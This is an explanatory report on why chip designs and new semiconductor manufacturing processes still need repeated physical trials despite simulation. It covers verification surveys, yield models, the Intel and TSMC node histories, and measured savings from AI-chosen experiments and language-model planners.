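Most new chips need at least one corrected version before they go into production, even though a computer can reproduce a chip's digital logic exactly. This is possible because the logic follows rules that its designers wrote, whereas drug developers have no comparable model of a patient. If simulation can replace physical trials in any field, it should be able to do so in chip design. In a long-running industry survey, about 30 percent of projects went into production from their first manufactured version, which engineers call first-silicon success. By 2026 the figure had fallen to 5 percent, although the tools for checking designs had kept improving.

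### How engineers check a design

Designers describe a chip in a specialized programming language, and software turns the description into a layout of transistors and wires. Before manufacture, engineers verify that the design meets its specification. This verification takes 49 percent of project time on custom chips, according to Siemens, which sells chip-design software.

The basic way to test a chip design before manufacture is simulation, in which a program calculates how the circuit would respond to chosen inputs, one clock cycle at a time. Engineers can inspect every signal, but the program runs far more slowly than a real chip. Emulation is faster because it uses special hardware to imitate the circuit. Engineers can also load the design into field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits they can rearrange after manufacture.

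Siemens says the practical limit is millions of cycles for simulation and a few billion for emulation. Knowles (2026), in *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*, reports that Siemens and the chip company Nvidia ran tens of trillions of cycles on FPGAs within days. A finished chip running at a billion cycles a second would complete ten trillion in less than three hours, so days of FPGA prototyping cover at most about a day of ordinary use.

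Running more cycles can't cover every case. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years. Engineers can instead use formal verification, in which software proves that a property, such as the sum being correct, holds for every input. A complete chip is usually too complicated for such a proof, so engineers apply the method to parts of it. The proof also covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down.

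### What a second version costs

Tapeout is the step in which engineers send the finished design to the factory. The factory first makes a set of masks, the patterned plates it uses to print each layer of the circuit. At 3 nm, one of the most advanced generations of manufacturing, a set costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Making the chips then typically takes three months or more.

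If the chips have a fault that software can't work around, engineers correct the design and the factory makes new chips, a process called a respin. Designers often scatter unused circuits across a chip so that they can fix some faults by changing only the wiring, which requires fewer new masks. These spare circuits are a form of design margin, like Hanford's spare fuel channels.

A first version that needs a respin may still run software but use too much power, for example, or have one broken feature. First-silicon success is therefore a stricter standard than reaching orbit on a first flight, and the two rates aren't directly comparable.

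### The Siemens and Wilson Research survey

Siemens has published surveys of chip engineers with the polling firm Wilson Research Group since 2007. Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) reports that about 30 percent of chip designs worked in their first manufactured version over the previous 20 years. That figure draws partly on two earlier surveys by another firm.

| Survey | First-silicon success | How the organizers found participants |
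|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | about 30% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | A company that supplies survey participants |
| 2026 | 5% | A company that supplies survey participants |

Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 survey participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGA designs. The 5 percent applies only to custom chips, so it represents about 16 people. With 320 respondents, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 percent.

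The change in recruitment is a bigger problem. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after 2024 as measurements of the same population. The newer surveys seem to include more people responsible for whole systems, who may know about more kinds of failure. Many participants also skipped some questions in 2024. The account of that year's recruitment is also inconsistent, because Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says its 597 participants came from industry lists.

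The fall from 24 to 14.4 percent could therefore be partly due to the new method. But success also fell within each period, from about 30 to 24 percent under the old method and from 14.4 to 5 percent under the new one, which makes the decline more believable than its exact size.

The survey also samples engineers rather than chips, so a project with 500 engineers is more likely to appear in it than one with five. The results may therefore overrepresent large, difficult designs. Siemens sells verification tools and benefits if customers believe that verification is going badly, though it left its own customer list out of the 2024 sample.

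### Why faults escape

Logic errors are still a major cause of respins, according to *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* from Siemens. Respondents also named firmware (the software built into a chip), safety, security, power, clocking and timing. *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, from SemiWiki, reports that the leading causes after logic in 2022 were analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of chips that work).

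Analog circuits handle continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros, so engineers can't simulate them as exactly as digital logic. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of designs with fewer than a million logic gates needed a respin because of analog problems. These designs were small by modern standards, and most of the problems occurred at older factories.

Logic errors are more surprising, because the simulation of logic is accurate. Designers miss them mainly because nobody simulated the situation that triggers them, or because the specification was wrong. A chip can follow a wrong specification perfectly in simulation and still not do what it should. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of chip-design software, attributed 70 percent of respins to design errors resulting from changed specifications.

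Faults can also arise between parts that work correctly on their own. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes designs that pass formal proofs and run software in emulation, but fail as finished products because of how hardware, software and power interact. The Saturn V's pogo vibration was a similar problem, though chip engineers can test a model of the whole system before building it.

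Manufacturing is not the main source of these faults. FPGA projects use chips that have already been manufactured, yet 98 percent of the FPGA participants who answered the question reported that at least one serious bug reached production.

### Better tools, more ambitious chips

The success rate for first versions most plausibly stayed at 30 percent for so long because designers used better tools to attempt more complicated chips. Siemens reports that over two decades, engineers adopted formal proofs, emulation and more systematic testing while their designs grew.

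A simple model shows how large the hidden improvement could have been. If serious faults escape independently, and an average of λ remain in the first version, the chance that none remain is:

first-silicon success = e^(−λ)

A success rate of 30 percent implies that engineers miss an average of 1.2 faults per design before the first chip is made. Over 20 years at the pace of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grows about a thousandfold. If the opportunities for error had grown as quickly, engineers could have missed only a thousandth as many errors per transistor to keep the success rate at 30 percent. The real improvement was probably smaller, because large chips contain many copies of the same circuits. But simulation could still have prevented far more errors even if the success rate stayed constant.

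By the same formula, a success rate of 5 percent implies three escaped faults. Engineers would have to catch 60 percent of the serious faults they now miss to return to a 30 percent success rate, and about 96 percent to reach 90 percent.

Recent designs do look more ambitious. Siemens reports that 97 percent of custom-chip projects now include at least one processor, and that many participants work on AI chips and other advanced processors. But the company that recruited participants may have found more of these people for reasons unrelated to any change in the designs. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, writes that the study doesn't establish that any one of these changes caused the fall in first-silicon success. The best way to test whether ambition explains the fall would be to track whether designs of similar complexity needed fewer respins over the years.

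### Schedule pressure and newcomers

Companies may also be checking their designs less thoroughly. Matt Graham of Cadence, which makes chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough staff. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, said his engineers repeatedly find faults within two or three weeks of joining a project, which he blamed on designers running out of time. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, some respins happen because companies skipped checks they could have made.

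The share of projects behind schedule rose from 66 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024. The rise is weak evidence that schedule pressure causes respins, because a respin also makes a project late.

Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, according to Schirrmeister. This can be reasonable if extra verification is slow. Suppose a respin takes six months, and two more months of verification would raise the chance of avoiding it from 20 to 40 percent. The extra work would take two months and save an average of only 1.2. A company in this position may use the first version partly as a test, as SpaceX does with Starship.

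Newcomers are another possible cause of the decline. Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips now design their own, and Foster says the decline is especially large among them. He thinks many of them underestimate how much verification a chip needs, partly because software companies are used to fixing products after release. New rocket companies have also failed more often than experienced ones.

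But newcomers can't plausibly explain the whole fall. Even if they never succeeded, and experienced companies still succeeded 30 percent of the time, five-sixths of the respondents would have to be newcomers to bring the average down to 5 percent. Foster also reports that experienced chipmakers are struggling with new packaging and manufacturing methods. Ambitious designs and rushed schedules probably make each other's effects worse, since a more complicated chip needs more checking in the same time.

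### AI in verification

AI was already common in verification when first-silicon success reached its lowest level. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants reported using AI beyond trials, but only 9 percent had integrated it broadly into their work. Participants most often used it to trace the causes of faults, write tests and analyze which parts of a design the tests had covered. They reported higher productivity and faster debugging as the main benefits.

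These figures don't show that AI failed to prevent respins. The survey counts older machine-learning and optimization methods as AI, and the published results don't compare similar projects with and without AI. Companies may also have used the time AI saved to design more chips or more complicated ones.

Industry managers at a Siemens event in Munich agreed that AI should make verification engineers faster but never replace them (Braun, 2026, *KI darf in der Chip-Verifikation nie das letzte Wort haben*). One reason for caution is that if an AI misreads a specification, it may put the same mistake into both the design and its tests, so the tests would pass.

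### Chips designed by AI agents

Several companies announced in 2026 that AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had designed most of a chip. The designs made with the least human help had not been manufactured when the companies announced them.

| Design | What AI did | Most realistic stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore | Went from a written specification to a layout | Simulation |
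| Frostbite | Designed a new processor architecture | Tests before manufacture |
| Redwood | Wrote and checked the logic for two human architects | Working FPGA prototype |
| Jalapeño | Helped carry out and optimize a human architecture | Manufactured chip |

Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that an AI agent took 12 hours to turn a 219-word specification into a layout for VerCore, a small processor from the startup Verkor.io. The processor's estimated performance was similar to that of a basic Intel processor from 2011. The layout used an academic model of a 7 nm process instead of a real factory's rules. The design would need more human work before production, according to *En AI har designat en Riscfemma* in the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen. The agent sometimes reasoned as if the circuit's description were software that ran one line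 at a time, whereas the parts of a circuit all operate at once.

Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that a startup claims its Frostbite processor design delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler processor core. The advantage falls to 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning, so the larger figure partly reflects that tuning.

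Redwood, an AI chip from the startup Architect Labs, has had a more realistic test. In 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, the company claims that its AI designed and checked the chip in under two weeks, that its tests covered more than 95 percent of the design, and that no faults appeared when it moved from simulation to an FPGA. The prototype runs AI models with billions of parameters. This is good evidence that the logic works, but an FPGA can't show whether the manufactured chip would reach its planned speed and power use. High coverage also doesn't mean that the tests tried every combination of events.

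OpenAI's AI chip Jalapeño is the strongest example of AI-assisted chip design in real silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. OpenAI says that AI helped it go from initial design to tapeout in nine months and improved one multiplier circuit by 56 percent over a human design. Humans remained responsible for the architecture. The time to tapeout doesn't show whether the first version was ready for production.

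If AI can reliably design a chip in two weeks and manufacturing takes four months, design will account for only about a tenth of each iteration. Avoiding one respin would then save far more time than making design instant.

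## New chip manufacturing processes: learning from wafers

Engineers develop new chip manufacturing processes mostly by trial. They expect the first silicon wafers made with a new process to carry few working chips. They run batch after batch, find out why chips failed and adjust the process, often for years after the chips go on sale. In this section, a full-system trial is a wafer that goes through every step of the process, and a component test covers one step or a short sequence of steps. Simulation has replaced many component tests, but engineers still need a large number of full-system trials.

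### Hundreds of steps and up to three months

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, with its own sequence of steps and its own rules for chip layouts. Names such as 3 nm and 2 nm no longer describe the size of any feature on the chip, and WikiChip's *Semiconductor fabrication process* calls the recent ones marketing names.

Factories build a chip in layers. For a typical layer, machines deposit a film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it through a mask, and etch away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves uncovered. An advanced process has 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before 7 nm production began. For 90 percent of chips to survive 1,000 independent steps, each step can ruin no more than about one chip in 9,500.

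The steps also affect one another. If a film is slightly too thick, the next etch may stop before it reaches the layer below, so a wire won't connect. Heat from a late step can disturb a transistor that an earlier step formed correctly. Kiel University's *Process Integration* describes the search for the best combination and sequence of steps as an art.

A factory typically takes 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, so newer processes, which use more layers, take longer. The 7 nm and 5 nm figures below were forecasts that assumed the older lithography machines. The last column assumes that engineers analyze each result instantly.

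| Node | Mask layers | Days in the factory | Sequential rounds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | about 40 | 9 |
| 14 and 10 nm | 60 | about 60 | 6 |
| 7 nm | 80–85 | 80–85 | 4 |
| 5 nm | 100 | about 100 | 3 or 4 |

Wafers spend much of this time waiting for a machine. They travel in boxes of 25, so a step that takes a minute per wafer can hold up the box for 45 minutes. One reader of the article commented that factories often aim for two to three times the theoretical minimum time. If so, perfect scheduling could cut the time by half or more, but it would require spare machines, which are very expensive.

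C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in July 2026 that developing a new node and bringing it to high-volume production takes five to seven years, with no shortcuts (TrendForce, *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target*, 2026). At four rounds a year, that leaves time for only 20 to 28 complete rounds, one after another.

### Running experiments side by side

Engineers fit more trials into those years by starting new batches before the old ones finish. If a batch takes 12 weeks and one starts every week, results arrive weekly after the first 12 weeks. However, 12 batches have already started by the time the first result comes in, so overlapping them saves much less time when each trial depends on the result of the previous one.

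Engineers also run "short loops," which include only the steps they are studying. These can produce results in days but can miss faults caused by the other steps.

Engineers also commonly split a batch, giving some wafers a new treatment at one step and the rest the old one. Suppose that yield, the share of chips that work, varies between wafers with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With 12 wafers in each group, the two averages could easily differ by eight points by chance, so engineers could miss a real improvement of five points. If the standard deviation were two points, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 1.6 points, and they would probably see the improvement.

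Bohn (1995), in *The Impact of Process Noise on VLSI Process Improvement*, used yield data from five factories to estimate how often experiments on wafers give misleading results. Process variation was high in all but the best factories, and it reduced how much they learned. A factory with a steadier process therefore learns more from the same number of wafers.

The way a factory is organized can also slow experiments. *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment* (Rastogi, 1999) studied an Intel development factory that also made chips for sale. Setting up an experiment there took a lot of communication and many signatures, even for small changes. In Rastogi's simulation of the factory's lithography machines, giving experimental batches priority greatly reduced their waiting time and barely delayed production.

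Chip History's *Faster learning cycles* divides each round into the time to form a question, the time to get an answer and the time to make a decision. When a batch of wafers spends 12 weeks in the factory, getting the answer takes up most of the round.

### How defects reduce yield

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random and that one is enough to ruin a chip:

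yield = exp(−area × defect density)

This formula matches the one for design faults that escape verification, except that here the average number of faults per chip is the chip's area multiplied by the number of defects per square centimeter.

| Chip area | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 61% | 90% |
| 6 cm² | 5% | 55% |

A process good enough for phone chips can therefore be nearly useless for large AI processors. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched. With moderate clustering, a common correction to the formula raises the estimate from 5 percent to about 16 percent. Designers can also save some defective chips by including spare circuits or by selling them with the faulty section switched off.

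A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across and has an area of about 707 cm², so reducing fatal defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm² means removing about 280 of the roughly 350 on each wafer.

Engineers inspect some wafers between steps with optical or electron-beam machines, and test every chip electrically at the end. The pattern of failures often suggests the cause. A fault at the same place in every exposure probably comes from the mask, and a ring of dead chips near the edge may come from uneven etching. Engineers then cut open a failed chip, examine it under an electron microscope, change a machine or a setting, and run more wafers to check whether the change worked. Semiconductor Digest's *Process Watch* argues that more inspection early in development can make these rounds fewer and shorter, because engineers can find faults before the wafer is finished.

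### TSMC's defect curves

TSMC has occasionally published how quickly defects fell on its new nodes. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reports that TSMC's 7 nm process had 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after high-volume production began. In August 2020 its 5 nm process was at 0.10 to 0.11, lower than 7 nm had been at the same stage. The simple formula gives a 6 cm² chip a yield of 58 percent at 0.09 defects per cm², and 52 to 55 percent at 0.10 to 0.11.

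In April 2025 TSMC showed defect density curves for its 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm processes, but *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) gives no values for them. The article is also inconsistent, because it says that the 2 nm process, N2, had fewer defects than 5 nm at the same stage and then that it started with more. Its comparison of N2 with 3 nm is clearer. In 2026 TSMC still said that defects were falling faster on N2, according to *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2026).

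If these company figures are right, TSMC has kept reducing defects about as quickly as before even though each process is more complicated than the last. Chip designers similarly used better tools to attempt harder designs. But the defect curves start only a few quarters before mass production, so they leave out most of the development work.

TSMC attributes faster improvement to larger volumes and to a wider variety of products, which expose more kinds of fault. However, *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that yields rise because of deliberate work to improve them, and that making more chips isn't enough by itself.

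### Intel's 10 nm delay

Intel led the industry in manufacturing when it began work on its 10 nm process, and it planned to sell the first chips in about 2016. In July 2015 it postponed them to the second half of 2017. In 2018 it shipped a small number of laptop processors with the graphics section disabled, and it again postponed high-volume production, to 2019. Yields were too low to make the chips economically. Intel didn't publish its yields, so the percentages reported at the time come from leaks or analysts' estimates.

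Intel had aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as on its 14 nm process, compared with the usual aim of about twice as many. It had to print these fine patterns with the older type of lithography, so some features needed four or more rounds of patterning, and a small misalignment in any round could ruin a chip. Intel also introduced cobalt in the thinnest wires and moved some electrical contacts directly on top of the transistors. Von Braun's rocket team had usually avoided making several major changes at once, because doing so makes a failure harder to trace.

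At about six complete rounds a year, a three-year delay allows 18 more rounds in sequence. Bob Swan, who became chief executive during the delay, later blamed the 2.7-fold target and said Intel would return to a twofold increase for the next node.

### Smaller steps at TSMC, and Intel's 18A

TSMC reached a similar density with its 7 nm process in 2018, also without the new lithography. It used the new machines for a few layers of a revised 7 nm process in 2019 and for more layers at 5 nm in 2020.

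TSMC was also cautious with N2. The process uses a new type of transistor, called gate-all-around, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel the current flows through. But N2 packs only about 15 percent more transistors into a mixed design than the previous process, according to Jacobs in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*. TSMC left another major change, supplying power from the back of the wafer, to a later process, A16, which it has since delayed from late 2026 to 2027.

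Intel introduced both changes at once in 18A, its competitor to N2. It had first tried the new power delivery on a test process with older transistors, which left fewer unknowns. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) reports that yields were low and unpredictable in early 2025. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, considered keeping 18A for the company's own products. By early 2026 yields were improving, but Intel's finance chief said that some wafers still yielded far more than others. By Bohn's argument, this variation would also have made each experiment less informative.

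Three public figures describe 18A's progress, and they don't fit together easily:

- In late 2025 Intel said that yield was improving by about 7 percent a month, which it called the industry average, according to HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength* (2025).
- In July 2026 the research firm BlueFin estimated that defects had probably fallen to about 0.1 per cm², as TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026) reports. This is an analyst's estimate, which Intel has not confirmed.
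- In November 2026 Tan said that yield had reached 70 percent, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. He didn't specify what kind of yield he meant.

The 7 percent monthly gain can't have been in percentage points for the whole year to November 2026, because 12 such gains would total 84 points, more than Tan's 70 percent yield. If yield instead grew by 7 percent of its current value each month, 70 percent in November 2026 implies about 31 percent a year earlier. BlueFin's estimate would give a 1 cm² chip a yield of 90 percent, well above Tan's figure. Both could be right if Tan was referring to a larger chip, or didn't count as good the chips that work but are too slow or use too much power.

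Commercial results are clearer. On 18 November 2026, Tan announced Intel's first outside customer for an improved version of its 18A process, called 18A-P, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). TSMC had been making N2 chips in volume since the fourth quarter of 2025. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* reports that N2 supplied 8 percent of TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3 percent in the second. That 8 percent was about $3.7 billion. In October, Wei said N2's yield was good but gave no percentage, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026).

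TSMC also has more customers and makes more wafers, so the size of its steps can't explain the whole difference. Intel's next process, 14A, reuses improved versions of both of 18A's new features. Intel says 14A is well ahead of where 18A was at the same stage. Its finance chief said the company had not seen such performance since 22 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. If these claims are true, the trials on 18A have reduced the number that 14A needs.

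Early yields from a new process can be higher than the yields of its eventual products. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC's A14 process, due for mass production in 2028, was already close to 90 percent yield on test memory in July 2026. Test memory consists of many identical cells, often with spares to replace faulty ones, so its yield poorly predicts the yield of a large processor.

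### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Intel's 10 nm process lacked extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a new technology that took more than 30 years to develop. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 in the older machines, so it can print much finer patterns. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

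In 1986 the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita reported the first images made with extreme ultraviolet lithography. American national laboratories and an Intel-led group of companies finished a full-scale test machine in 2001. ASML, the Dutch company that now makes all the commercial machines, delivered two demonstration models to research centers in 2006 and more advanced prototypes from 2010. Chipmakers began high-volume production only in 2018 and 2019.

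The early images had shown that the optics could work. Much of the remaining time went into making the light bright enough for a factory while keeping tin from coating the mirrors. The prototypes of the early 2010s produced roughly 10 watts of usable light, and factories needed about 250. As with the F-1 rocket engine, most of the engineering remained to be done after the principle had worked on a small scale.

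Once it worked, EUV made later trials easier. Cutress notes that one EUV step can replace four older ones, so there are fewer chances to add a defect. A manager at ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that at 7 nm, EUV could shorten a wafer's time in the factory by at least a month. One reader objected that an EUV machine then processed only about 1,000 wafers a day, against 5,000 for an older one, so the time saved depended on how many machines a factory bought.

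### Engineers against algorithms

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled experiment on whether algorithms could develop one manufacturing step with fewer trials than people. The researchers worked at Lam Research, which makes etching machines. One experiment on a real machine costs more than $1,000. Engineers typically test about a hundred combinations of pressure, power, gas flow and other settings, out of potentially trillions.

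The researchers built a simulation of a machine that etches a deep, narrow hole in glass-like silicon dioxide. Players chose a recipe of 11 settings and received six measurements and a picture of the resulting hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch another $1,000. The aim was to meet all the specifications at the lowest cost. A random recipe had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting them all.

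Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The more experienced engineers spent about half as much to make the same progress. The best player spent $105,000, enough for about 84 recipes in 21 batches at the engineers' average of four recipes per batch.

The three algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. They started with 32 random recipes and no prior information about etching. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. They let one of the losing attempts continue, and it eventually succeeded at a cost of $739,000.

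The researchers then gave the algorithms the best engineer's early results and a narrower range of settings to search. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone. The cost was higher if the handover came too early, because the algorithm had too little guidance, or too late, because engineers made slow progress when they had to meet all six specifications at once.

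The algorithms could cut the cost of development without saving much time. They tested one recipe per batch, at $2,000 a batch, while an engineer typically tested four at once for $5,000. If the engineer handed over after spending $20,000, the algorithm would have needed 16 more batches to finish, compared with about 17 for the engineer working alone. An algorithm that proposed several recipes per batch might save time as well as money.

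The experiment also covered only one step out of hundreds, on a simulated machine whose behavior didn't drift. Richard Gottscho, one of the researchers, later acknowledged in *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development* that the simulation was "not precisely predictive." The combined method relied on the best of only six engineers, and the researchers found the best time to hand over to the algorithm by trying several. But the algorithms had no prior knowledge and ignored the pictures. An AI that had studied the physics of etching might not need an engineer to start the work.

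Lam said in 2023 that it was using the lessons in its own development work, according to *AI for IC process technology development* (2023). This is a company statement, not a measured saving on real machines. Other researchers have trained models to predict etch results directly. *EPreNet* (2026) cites one that predicted how far etched patterns would depart from the intended ones, with an average error of just under 15 percent. Such a model could help engineers reject bad settings, but it falls well short of the atomic-scale accuracy that Kanarik and colleagues say process development needs.

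### Which trials simulation replaces

Simulation works best where the physics is well understood or engineers already have many measurements. They can calculate how light will pass through a mask and correct the pattern before anyone makes it. They can also compare transistor shapes and check whether a sequence of films and etches should produce the intended structure. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* (2026) reviews AI models that make such calculations faster or learn from process variations. These methods remove many trials of designs and settings that would clearly have failed.

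Simulation is much less able to replace the final tuning of a new process. Small errors matter most near the target, and engineers have few measurements of a new combination of materials. Kanarik calls this shortage "the little data problem" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI And Engineering Expertise In The Fab*. Simulation also can't identify which machine is shedding particles this week, or show that hundreds of real steps will work together on thousands of wafers.

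Engineers have to repeat some trials even after the process works. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that part of what engineers learn applies only to the factory where they developed the process, so they lose that part when they move production elsewhere. Intel tries to limit this loss by copying its development factory's machines and settings as exactly as it can.

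## AI systems that choose the experiments: measured savings

Most direct measurements of how many trials AI saves come from chemistry and materials laboratories, where experiments are cheap enough that researchers can run the same search twice, choosing the trials differently each time. The algorithms typically need about a sixth as many trials as random selection. Fewer studies compare them with experienced people, and the results of those studies vary more. AI systems based on language models have not yet clearly outperformed older statistical methods, although they have run some large experiments with little human planning.

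### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to pick the next one. The algorithm is usually a form of Bayesian optimization, the method Lam Research tested against its engineers in the etching game. It chooses experiments that are likely to give a good result or to make its predictions less uncertain.

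The usual measure of the saving is the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = trials needed by a baseline method ÷ trials needed by the algorithm

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 33 published comparisons of how many trials random sampling and an algorithm needed to reach the same target. Random sampling needed between 1.3 and 100 times as many trials, with a median of 6 (for example, 60 trials instead of ten). Only seven of the comparisons came from real experiments with both methods. The others used tables of earlier results or computer models in place of a laboratory.

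The published factors may be too favorable. Of the 111 studies of self-driving laboratories that Adesiji and colleagues found, only 40 percent measured performance directly, and a team with a disappointing result has less reason to report it.

### Why the baseline decides the result

Nineteen of the 33 factors compare an algorithm with random sampling, which few scientists would use to plan an experiment. The examples below, all from the same review, show how much the factor varies with the problem and the baseline.

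| Aim of the search | Baseline | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Better palladium films | Random sampling | 100 |
| Tougher mechanical structures | A regular grid of designs | 18 or 56 |
| Tougher mechanical structures, using simulations | The same algorithm without simulations | 10 |
| Battery electrolytes that conduct better | Random sampling | 6 |
| The best temperature for making a material | Human experts | 1.3 |

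The savings factors of 18 and 56 come from the same experiment, in which researchers tested 600 designs on a grid three times each, for a total of 1,800 tests. The factors differ because each uses a different toughness target.

The tenfold saving from simulation is more useful evidence about design, because both searches used the same kind of algorithm. One search received the results of computer simulations before its first physical test, and it needed a tenth as many physical tests as the search without them. Engineers understand the mechanics of such structures well, so the saving might be smaller in a field with weaker theory.

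The same algorithm can look impressive or ordinary depending on what it is compared with. In a made-up example where one recipe in 100 is good enough, random sampling takes 100 trials on average to find one. An algorithm that takes 17 has an acceleration factor of about 6 against random sampling, but only 1.3 against an experienced chemist who would have taken 22.

The 1.3 in the table comes from a simulated search in which temperature was the only setting. Human experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best value, and the algorithm took ten. People may do worse with more settings to adjust. The review also lists a study of battery electrolytes in which random sampling outperformed a human by a factor of 1.3 and an algorithm outperformed random sampling by a factor of 6. If both factors refer to the same target, the algorithm needed about an eighth as many trials as the human.

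In the largest comparison between an algorithm and people, 50 expert chemists tried to improve the yield of a reaction with ten adjustable features. After five experiments the chemists' yields were 15 percent higher than the algorithm's, because their knowledge helped them most while the algorithm had little data. By the 15th experiment the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

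### Language models as planners

A language model has learned from much of the scientific literature, so it might combine the chemists' early advantage with the algorithm's later one. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether such models use experimental results at all by shuffling the results, so that the models received one experiment's outcome labelled as another's. The models did as well with shuffled results as with true ones, which suggests that they were relying on what they had learned in training. Standard statistical methods consistently did better than the models. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes the same procedure as a pass-or-fail test, in which an AI planner passes only if shuffling the results changes its choices.

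Newer language models do respond to results, but not very well. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading language models on seven problems, including protein engineering and catalyst design. The models chose batches of experiments and received the results from tables of earlier measurements. No model clearly beat the average statistical method across the seven problems, although language models did beat the best statistical method on two.

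Akke and colleagues also removed chemical names and descriptions from the prompts to measure how much the models' knowledge helped. That knowledge saved about one batch of experiments on average, but the uncertainty range included no saving. It was sometimes harmful, as when GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the chemical that worked best in one of the reactions.

The models reacted too strongly to new results and kept choosing experiments similar to those whose results they already had. Their written reasoning mentioned exploring 92 percent of the time, yet nearly all the statistical methods explored more. These tests used stored data instead of a live laboratory. GPT-5.4 is also older than OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so current systems may do better.

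A contest in a real laboratory had a similar result. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a catalyst with 25 adjustable features, in which human experts and a language model each had 160 experiments. The experts found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs by the model. The model had concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. But it saved time, because its reasoning took about one hour, compared with 34.7 person-hours for the experts, and it ran experiments twice as fast.

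Möller and colleagues therefore divided the work in their own system between a language model, which sets up the search and deals with problems, and Bayesian optimization, which usually picks the experiments. In a five-day test on a chemical reaction, the system raised the yield from 30 to 59 percent in 23 experiments. It cost less and used much less starting material than a search directed by people, but this was one comparison on one reaction.

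In another test, the system was supposed to find a liquid mixture that met a surface at an angle of 65 degrees, give or take one degree. It detected and corrected a measurement fault partway through, but got no closer than 67.8 degrees. It concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach the target, and the researchers agreed. Recognizing this can also save trials, by avoiding further experiments with the same ingredients.

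### The OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment

The largest of these experiments combined OpenAI's language model GPT-5 with a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of making protein without living cells, a process that uses the contents of broken-open bacteria, a DNA template and a mixture of other chemicals. Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds of experiments over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Each plate in the table held up to 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.

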